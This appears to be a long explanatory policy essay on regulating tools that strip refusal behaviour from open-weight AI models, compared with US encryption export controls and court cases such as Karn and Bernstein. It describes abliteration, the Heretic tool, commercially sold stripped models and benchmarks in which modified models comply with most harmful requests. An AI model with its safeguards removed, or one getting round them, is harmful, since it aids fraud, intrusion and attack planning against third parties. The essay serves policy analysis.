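# Regulating Tools That Remove AI Safeguards: Lessons from Encryption Export Controls, DeCSS and Printable Gun Files

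## What are safeguard-removal tools, and why compare them with older code?

Developers train AI language models to refuse some requests, such as those for an explosives recipe or for code to break into a hospital's network. A safeguard-removal tool is software or a service whose main function is to remove this behaviour from a model. The tools work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. By 2026 a person with a cheap laptop and no training in machine learning could use one.

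Safeguard-removal tools are new, but governments have dealt with similar problems before. For decades the United States required a licence to send strong encryption software abroad. In 2000 film studios sued to stop websites from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. From 2013 federal officials, and later several states, tried to keep files for 3D-printed guns off the internet. The code in these disputes cost almost nothing to copy, and its publishers argued in court that it was speech. Safeguard-removal tools also cost almost nothing to copy, and their publishers could make the same argument, so the older disputes are a natural guide to what a law against the tools could achieve.

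### Open weights and refusal training

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the software turns a prompt into a reply. A company that sells a closed model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps this file on its own servers. Customers send prompts and receive replies, so the company can watch for abuse, retrain the model or close an account.

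The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file instead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some of these models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. It also notes that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability.

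AI models learn to refuse requests through training. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by Michigan Public, describes "legions of workers" who teach models when and how to decline. The training adjusts a model's weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply to a certain kind of prompt. Models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain that they also refuse innocent ones.

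Refusals are a pattern in the same numbers, called weights, that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Refusal training makes some answers unlikely but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so removing the refusals takes a fairly small change. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Removing refusals by editing the weights directly, instead of retraining the model, is commonly called "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

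Removal changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt worded to draw a forbidden answer from a model whose safeguards are still there. The developer of a closed model can notice a jailbreak and train against it. A modified model, meaning a copy of an open-weight model without its refusal behaviour, stays modified and runs on a machine the developer can't see, and the developer can't take the original back. Thinking Machines Lab publishes open-weight models and regards safe ones as public goods, but its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) still treats every release as irreversible.

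### The tools and the modified models in 2026

Removing refusals used to take time and expertise. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it once required a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. One reason is Heretic, a free program by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. Alice found that Heretic had grown more popular since February on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In December, NEWSru.co.il's *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026) reported that Weidmann had died.

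Most users never need to run such a program, because other people publish the results. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Other counts can't be added to this trend because they use different search terms. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, using several labels besides "abliterated". *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories a year earlier, but its search was much broader and included words like "unlock" and "roleplay". The tenfold rise is the best of these figures for measuring growth, because it compares like with like. It still counts only listings, and doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for.

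Sokhansanj looked at downloads and cautioned that Hugging Face does not report them per user. The modified models were spread across thousands of listings, but the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads. More than half of the models came in a format meant for consumer hardware.

Stripped models are also sold commercially. Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, that shares its name with the technique, sells access to models whose safeguards it has already removed. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), from the German technology publisher heise online, describes the business as both useful to security teams and a new source of misuse risk. The company made its September 2026 model from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released the month before. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company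 Is Building a Model*, the company advertises the product for offensive cyber work that other models refuse, and seems to be courting developers annoyed by refusals from mainstream models, especially Anthropic's. A spokesperson said its models still won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

The company also advertises on its website that the base model's reasoning and coding ability carry over unchanged. The research that Sokhansanj reviews found no substantial loss of general performance after safeguards were removed in the cases it tested, but testers have measured losses in some other modified models, and results at the largest scale are less certain.

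Gizmodo reports that no US federal rule requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model, and the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

### How much difference removal makes

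Testers have measured the effect of removing safeguards by sending harmful requests to models with and without them and counting the replies that comply. Sokhansanj used prompts about election disinformation, criminal instruction and evading regulation. Unmodified models complied with 18.8% of these prompts, while modified models complied with 74.1% on average. The size of the modified models made little difference, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion.

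Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested for misuse closer to what people fear most. In the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it put prompts to 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed) and graded nearly 2,500 replies. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse in the group's catalogue. They came in three versions: one stated a harmful purpose, one gave no harmful purpose, and one presented the user as a researcher. The testers judged whether a reply gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could gather from web searches in a similar time.

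The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they gave a warning and then the full answer. Around a third of all replies gave meaningful help beyond what a search would return. Two of the 27 models had been modified, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The results for intact models matter as much here as those for modified ones. Intact models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. A modified model's compliance rate therefore looks less dramatic than it would if intact models always refused.

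The pilot is limited by its tiny sample of two modified models. The testers also sent each prompt only once, in text, with no follow-ups or jailbreak attempts, so they treat their figures as lower bounds. They are probably right about the intact models, since a persistent user could get those to comply more often. But a model that already complies with every request can't comply more often, so more persistent testing would probably narrow the gap between intact and modified models. Compliant answers can also be wrong, particularly from a small model.

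The danger a removal tool adds also depends on how strong the original safeguards were. It adds less to a model whose safeguards a cleverly worded prompt can already bypass most of the time, as seems to have been the case with GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models, though Fasano and colleagues have an interest in that comparison because they work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports that they also removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, and that in one set of tests the model then complied with every harmful request.

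### What people do with modified models

Defenders of the tools reasonably argue that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. Security teams do "red-teaming", attacking their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a model that won't discuss attacks is little use for that. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

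In July 2026, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion into its systems, so the company turned to the open-weight GLM 5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The episode is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It is weaker evidence in favour of removal tools, because a closed model that recognised verified defenders might have worked just as well.

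Weidmann also told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable for everyone, and that leaving unrestricted models to the powerful alone would make their power permanent. He compared a model to a search engine, and told Stokel-Walker that removal "turns a model into an answering machine". One can share his worry about concentrated power and still doubt the comparison, because a search engine doesn't praise the ideas of a lonely and angry person. Hunter was concerned by how cheerfully the modified models he had seen praised the idea of building a bomb.

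The public record of misuse is thin and mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public gives these examples:

- Several accounts on the social network X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.
- A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found the post.
- On a cybercrime forum, a user wanted help with scam calls that an AI model had refused to give, and another user recommended Heretic.

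Tech Against Terrorism separately counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But that total covers AI tools in general, and people have planned violence with ordinary chatbots too. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious cyberattack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights.

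It is hard to judge how reassuring this is. Modified models run on private machines and leave no log with any company, so misuse would rarely come to light unless an investigator seized the computer. A month is also a short time. The record so far is consistent with either a small problem or a larger one that investigators can't yet see.

### Five things a law could target

"Banning safeguard removal" could mean at least five different laws, and they would fall on different people.

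| Target | In the AI case | Nearest older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The published technique | Research papers on how models produce refusals | A mathematician's paper on a cipher |
| The tool | Heretic | DeCSS |
| The modified model | A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face | A film copied from a DVD, without its lock |
| The hosted service | Abliteration's paid access | A workshop that makes guns from the files |
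| The harmful use | Fraud, computer intrusion, planning an attack | Selling pirated films, shooting someone |

A law against the technique would mainly affect researchers, including those who study refusals in order to make them harder to remove. A law against the harmful use affects only wrongdoers and mostly exists already, since fraud is a crime whatever software the fraudster used. But it usually applies only after someone has been hurt.

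The tool is easy to confuse with the modified model it produces, and a law that covered only one would leave the other available. The thousands of stripped copies on Hugging Face would still work if Heretic disappeared, and anyone with the tool could make more if those copies were removed. Ripped films are similar, because one person can unlock a film and any number of people can download the result. Printable guns require more of the user, who still needs a printer, some parts and time to turn the file into a weapon.

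Hosted services are the easiest to regulate. Abliteration has an address, customers and presumably a bank account, and its few remaining refusals show that an operator can decide what its model will answer. Lawyers and policy analysts call such a service a choke point, meaning a place where a few actors can stop many users. Platforms like Hugging Face are also choke points, and Hugging Face has removed at least one modified model whose uploader marketed it for cyberattacks.

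### What the older code defeated

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government wanted to control this software because it defeated surveillance by making intercepted messages unreadable to police and spies. But encryption's main function is to protect people, and banks and shops needed it as much as anyone with something to hide. A safeguard-removal tool also has useful applications, but its function is to remove a protection.

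DeCSS is closer in form to a safeguard-removal tool, because it was also written to undo a restriction that another party had deliberately put into a product. Film studios scrambled their DVDs with a copy lock, the Content Scramble System, and only licensed players could lawfully unscramble them. DeCSS unscrambled them without a licence, which let people copy films and also let them use computers with no approved player to watch discs they had bought. The DVD lock protected the studios' own income, whereas refusals largely protect strangers, such as the target of the scam call or the people in the building.

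In that respect, printable gun files are the better match. US law requires licensed manufacturers to put serial numbers on guns and licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers. Someone who prints a gun at home can bypass both and make a weapon that police can't trace. The files defeat the serial-number and licensing system without breaking any lock, because they make the factory and the shop unnecessary. Defense Distributed, the Texas nonprofit that became notorious for publishing them in the mid-2010s, has since moved into AI. In October 2026 its founder, Cody Wilson, presented what he billed as an AI that can generate guns, according to Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts ‘AI That Can Generate Guns’*.

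### The legal terms

Most of the disputes took place in the United States, and a few terms from its law come up again and again.

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in a Texas office can count as an export. But under the published exclusion, most information and software already made public falls outside the rules. This exclusion is nearly the whole problem for open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right choke points.

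Requiring a licence to publish something raises a problem under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution. Lawyers call such a requirement a prior restraint, meaning a government measure that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would harm national security.

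All of this assumes that code is speech. Programmers write and read source code, the text of a program. Another program translates it into object code, which machines run but hardly anyone can read. A court may treat the two differently, because source code looks more like an essay or a recipe and object code more like a machine part. Model weights fit neither description well, since nobody wrote them line by line or can read them like a program.

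Lawyers distinguish coverage, which is whether free-speech law applies to an act, from protection, which is whether that law shields the act from restriction. Two companies that agree to fix prices do it with words, but courts punish them without applying any First Amendment test because the agreement falls outside coverage. If publishing a removal tool is covered, the government must justify restricting it and may still succeed.

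How hard that is depends on the test a court applies. A law that targets speech for its message usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is milder, a court upholds a law that serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, if the law burdens no more speech than needed. In the classic example, from 1968, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The government wanted the cards intact so that it could run the draft, regardless of what he meant to express by burning his. Choosing between the tests is harder for code, because the same text can teach a reader and operate a machine, and the choice depends largely on which of those functions the court thinks the law targets.

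## How did the United States control encryption exports, and why did it retreat?

Until the end of 1996, US law classed most encryption software as a munition. Anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence from the State Department, whose munitions list also included tanks and missiles. The list covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy", as quoted in the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a two-year study for Congress.

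The classification made sense when almost no one but soldiers, diplomats and spies used strong ciphers. According to the National Research Council, cryptography in the United States was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until the 1970s. By the 1990s, software companies wanted to build encryption into browsers and office programs, and US information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad.

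Officials kept the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, although senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to foreign messages. Officials also wanted to know what companies were building, and companies had to show them when applying for a licence.

### How the licensing worked

The State Department decided most export applications case by case. It could take as long as it liked and refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest. Its reasons were sometimes classified, so an applicant might never learn what to change. The Commerce Department kept a less restrictive list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal, and consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Companies therefore tried to have their products moved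 from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's.

Companies usually did this for mass-market software by shortening the key. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, a program qualified if it used one of two named ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. The State Department checked by sending the company a key and test data and comparing the encrypted result with the correct one. The conditions also set a 512-bit limit, which caused trouble two decades later, on the public-key numbers that two computers use to agree on a secret key.

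Some products escaped the 40-bit limit. Software that only handled bank transactions could use encryption of any strength, and officials usually licensed stronger products for the foreign offices of US companies. But approval could be slow. One company told the National Research Council that it was still waiting more than a year after officials had called its application a rubber-stamp matter.

The internet made the rules harder to apply because it was unclear whether posting a program on a US website counted as exporting it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department seemed to accept one solution, which was to put the program in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a notice restricting it to American and Canadian users.

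### What 40, 56 and 128 bits mean

A key is a string of ones and zeros. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message but doesn't have the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), therefore has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values as a 40-bit key.

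In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | About 2,750 years |
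| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁵ years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys, so the expected times are half those for a full search. Faster computers shorten all these times by the same proportion, which matters a great deal for 56-bit keys but hardly at all for 128-bit keys.

Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, had broken 40-bit encryption before the student did. In the summer of 1995 he used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to decrypt a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers. He pointed out that many people had access to that much computing power. A National Research Council committee looked for an analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, found none, and concluded that the number was most likely a political compromise.

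### PGP and the printed book

The licensing system depended on companies that had products to sell and reputations to protect. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, had no sales department and no licence application that officials could delay. The AI tool Heretic is similar in this respect.

The American software engineer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP in a hurry. A 1991 Senate bill included a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes a race to publish before the government could suppress such software. He gave the program to a couple of friends, and it reached the internet the next day, 6 June 1991, according to his *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021).

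PGP soon spread abroad. By September 1993, a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, had subpoenaed two publishers of the program (Markoff, 1993, *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, New York Times). Zimmermann faced a possible felony charge, though his lawyer maintained that he had never intentionally exported PGP. The investigation did not slow the program's spread, and Zimmermann thought the publicity had helped. By late 1994, PGP had become the worldwide de facto standard for encrypted email.

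Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in January 1996. They would not give their reasons, and they warned people not to infer a change of policy, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, stressed that the law had not changed. He said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first".

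The State Department had already cleared for export a textbook containing encryption source code, presumably because banning a book that anyone could find in a library would have looked absurd. So in 1995 Zimmermann published PGP's complete source code as a book with MIT Press, which readers could scan and turn back into software. Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen in Germany, did so. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) noted that international book distributors seemed to ignore the foreword's warning that the book might not be exportable.

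Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997 with version 5 of PGP. They bought 12 volumes containing some 6,000 pages of code and took them to Norway. More than 70 people from across Europe spent over 1,000 hours turning the pages back into a program, according to the project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008). The export rules exempted printed source code, so the result was legal.

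People outside the United States could get the software without scanning it. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that a copy from MIT's website, which tried to block foreign downloads, was already on a server in the Netherlands. But scanning produced a copy that a European company could use without worrying about how it had left the United States. It also showed that the rules treated identical text differently on paper and on a disk, which was hard to defend as a security measure once scanners were common.

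### The Clipper chip and key escrow

The Clinton administration tried to offer people strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had its own key. The government would keep a copy, split between two agencies, and investigators could obtain it with legal authority, an arrangement called key escrow. The scheme was voluntary, but Zimmermann saw the export controls as a way to discourage alternatives.

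Few people bought the phones. Foreign customers had little reason to choose a device whose keys the American government held, and many Americans disliked the idea too. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, found that a user could bypass the escrow feature and still encrypt calls with the chip, so the people investigators most wanted to hear could have used it without giving the government access.

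Officials moved the idea of holding copies of keys from hardware into the export rules. In 1995 they proposed looser export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if a suitable party held copies of the keys. Later versions of the proposal were called "key recovery". Congress had put no limits on encryption inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that export rules could still affect what Americans bought, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions.

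### The move to the Commerce Department

The National Research Council published its study in 1996. Its committee of 16 included lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence backgrounds, which made it hard to dismiss as a software industry lobby. It concluded that widespread encryption was inevitable and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages, but it recommended relaxing the export controls gradually rather than abolishing them. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, the committee advised the government to make products with 56-bit DES easy to export, raise the limit as technology improved, and avoid pushing key escrow aggressively.

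The administration accepted only part of this. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. But the State and Defense Departments, the NSA and the FBI all kept the right to review applications, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a law firm's analysis. Companies could export products of any strength that included key recovery. They could also export 56-bit products without it for two years if they worked on adding it.

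In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, showed that keys at the 56-bit limit could be broken. Its purpose-built machine, which had cost less than $250,000, found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tested roughly 90 billion keys a second, about 100,000 times as many as the MIT student's computer, and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. A 128-bit key would still have taken it billions of times the age of the universe.

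The demonstration embarrassed officials who had described DES as hard to break. Later that year the administration loosened the controls on 56-bit products, retreated from its demands for key recovery, and let companies sell stronger encryption to insurers and some other customers. In December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 33 states, agreed to lift controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. The arrangement later covered hacking software too.

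### The January 2000 rule

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop the limit on key length for most customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), the Commerce Department rule that put this into effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. Companies could also sell "retail" (widely available) products to foreign governments. The rule excluded seven countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. USIA (2000), a US government news service, reported that foreign employees of American computer companies also no longer needed an export licence to work on encryption in the United States.

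Most finished products still had to pass a technical review, but a company could generally begin selling to non-government customers 30 days after it filed a complete request. A programmer who published source code without charging a licence fee for commercial use only had to email the government a copy or its web address. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country, which settled the question behind the directory with the changing name.

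In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration eased the rules again for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, dropping the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers.

### Why the government gave way

The software industry said the controls were costing it billions of dollars, but nobody could establish the true figure. One survey counted $160 million in known losses for 1993. In the same year the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. The two numbers measure different things, and lost sales are hard to identify because a foreign customer who expects trouble with a licence may never contact an American company. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The industry's complaint was persuasive even without a reliable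 figure, and many members of Congress were willing to listen to it.

The complaint became stronger as foreign companies supplied encryption that American companies could not freely export. America's allies had agreed in 1991 to lift export controls on mass-market encryption software, and *Crypto Law Survey* (Koops, 2005) records that most of them followed the agreement while the United States kept separate rules. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than DES.

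A count of products is weak evidence about competition, because it includes items that hardly anyone bought. Hoffman and colleagues gathered most of their new information from the web and received part of their funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls. They judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Three years earlier, the National Research Council had been less impressed by foreign products. It found a British one that accepted a single character as a key, though it doubted that American security products were any better.

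The German company Brokat, which sold software for internet banking, is better evidence. It entered the business because German banks could not get strong enough encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market, according to a government advisory panel quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption accounted for a tenth or less of its revenue. Because of the controls, American companies had lost a market for banking software, in which encryption was one feature among many.

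Brokat also illustrates how online commerce made the old rules harder to maintain. The exemption for banks had worked when banks were nearly the only businesses that sent money electronically. Once shops and their customers did it too, officials had to keep adding exceptions. They eased the rules for financial institutions in 1996 and for insurers in 1998, and by 2000 they had added exceptions for health care and online merchants. The January 2000 rule replaced these exceptions with a general permission, apparently because officials could no longer justify refusing the remaining customers.

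The courts added pressure near the end. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held, in a suit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that the licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The White House announced its new policy four months later. The ruling does not fully explain that policy, because the administration had been loosening the controls since 1996 and the policy also freed finished products, which the ruling did not cover. The litigation probably had the most influence on the special treatment of public source code, since the government had good reason to make that part of the rules defensible before another court reviewed it.

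Of these causes, commerce and foreign supply explain most of the retreat. The failure to contain PGP explains less, since the government kept the controls for more than eight years after the program spread abroad.

The government stopped trying to delay ordinary buyers but kept some controls. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it still reviewed products before sale, received reports afterwards and required licences for sales of strong encryption to some foreign governments, so it could still see what companies were making. These remaining controls support the view of the cryptographer Ian Grigg, quoted by Muffett in *The PGPi scanning project*, that the change was "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable".

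### What remains today

Encryption is still subject to export control, but most exporters now face paperwork rather than refusals. Companies ship many products under a licence exception called ENC. Some classify their own products and send the Commerce Department an annual report, while others must submit a product for review and wait 30 days. Some sales to foreign governments, such as sales of powerful network equipment, can still require a licence, and embargoed countries remain off limits.

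In March 2021, the Commerce Department dropped the email notification rule for public source code that uses standard cryptography, so a programmer can now post an ordinary encryption library without notifying the government. The department kept the rule for "non-standard" cryptography, which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has approved and nobody has published.

### Did the delay work?

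The National Research Council believed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. Most people used whatever security came with their browser or word processor and didn't look for a separate program such as PGP, even though it was free and strong. A rule that weakened a handful of American products therefore affected millions of users.

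The length of the delay is much harder to estimate. Encryption was also uncommon inside the United States, where anyone could legally use it, so lack of interest may explain much of the delay. But the comparison is imperfect because the controls also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption as a boxed product and a 40-bit version as a download, which foreigners could access. More Americans used the download because it was easier to get. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States, which the FBI considered a benefit.

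The delay was also least useful against the targets that mattered most to intelligence agencies. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and hostile governments were unlikely to comply with American software licences. The controls mainly preserved access to the communications of people who had never thought much about security. That access could still be valuable because such people send many messages, but outsiders can't check how much intelligence it produced.

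### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The export controls continued to cause harm after they ended. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website (HTTPS), the browser and server first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s, designers included "export-grade" options to comply with US law. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them to stay compatible with old software.

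In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on these leftovers. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could make them use a 512-bit key of the kind the export rules had once required. The browser had to have a particular bug, but many did, including versions of Safari and Internet Explorer. The attacker could then work out the secret key by factoring a large number, which took several hours on ordinary hardware, and read or change what passed over the connection. Many servers kept using the same key until they restarted, so the attacker could reuse the factored key on later connections.

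Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the weak keys. The share was 26.3% among all HTTPS servers and 9.6% among those at the million most popular domain names. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) that export-grade encryption was "by no means as extinct as we thought it was". A week later, after operators rushed to fix their servers, the share of trusted servers at risk had fallen to 6.5%. The US Senate's site was still on the researchers' list.

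Logjam, disclosed two months after FREAK, exploited a flaw in the design of the connection itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, reports that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the top million domains supported the vulnerable export-grade option. It gives the share among all servers with trusted certificates as 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could spend a week on calculations for that number and then break individual connections in about a minute.

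These figures count servers that were open to attack, and neither team measured how often anyone attacked them. Export rules led to the weak options, but programmers and administrators share the blame because they left those options in place for 15 years after the law changed. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, built the most common of the weak prime numbers into their software in 2005, five years after companies became free to export strong encryption. About a year after Logjam, roughly 1% of servers still supported the export-grade option it exploited, according to David Adrian in Threatpost.

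## What did the courts decide about publishing encryption code?

Three Americans sued the government in the 1990s over its controls on encryption source code. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to send a disk abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish a cipher he had designed. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post a few programs on his course website. Karn lost. Bernstein won a celebrated ruling that the court later withdrew, and Junger won a ruling that still stands but left the export rules in force.

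A federal lawsuit starts in a district court, usually before one judge. The loser can appeal to a regional court of appeals, called a circuit, where three judges normally hear the case. Their decision binds only the district courts in that region, though judges elsewhere may find it persuasive. A larger group of the circuit's judges can also agree to rehear a case, which is called en banc review. None of the three disputes reached the Supreme Court.

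### Karn: the book and the disk

Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed source code for several ciphers. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether its munitions rules covered the book, and within three weeks officials told him they did not. He then asked about a disk containing the same code. Officials classed the disk as a munition and rejected two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

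Karn argued in court that treating the book and the disk differently was arbitrary and that restricting the disk violated his freedom of speech. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected every claim with some impatience. He thought Karn had failed to persuade Congress and the President and was now turning to the courts.

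The arms-export statute barred judges from reviewing a decision to class something as a munition, so Richey considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code on the disk, including the comments that programmers write for each other and computers ignore, and asked whether the restriction was valid anyway. In a footnote, he described source code as "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function", which suggests that he doubted the assumption.

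Karn argued that the disk was pure speech and that restricting it required strict scrutiny. Richey replied that the test depends on the government's reason for a restriction, not on the form of the restricted item. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages and did not object to any idea in Schneier's code, so Richey applied the intermediate test from the draft-card case.

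Karn seemed to have a good argument under intermediate scrutiny. Foreigners could already get the same ciphers from the book or the internet, so controlling the disk achieved little. Richey refused to consider this argument because the President had judged that the spread of encryption would harm the United States, and he would not second-guess a foreign policy decision. Intermediate scrutiny does little to limit the government if a court takes its word for both the danger and the usefulness of the rule.

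The judge also found it rational to treat paper and disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. But only the first person has to type in the code, since everyone after that can copy the file.

Karn appealed, but President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department before the appeals court could rule, and in 1997 the court sent the case back. After the January 2000 rule freed public source code, Karn let the court dismiss his suit as moot (no live dispute remained). He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that this was less satisfying than winning, but "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

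### Bernstein and Snuffle

Bernstein designed a cipher called Snuffle while at the University of California, Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and two C programs, and later restated the code as instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. In June 1995, four months after he sued, it conceded that he could export the paper without a licence, but it still restricted the instructions as a munition.

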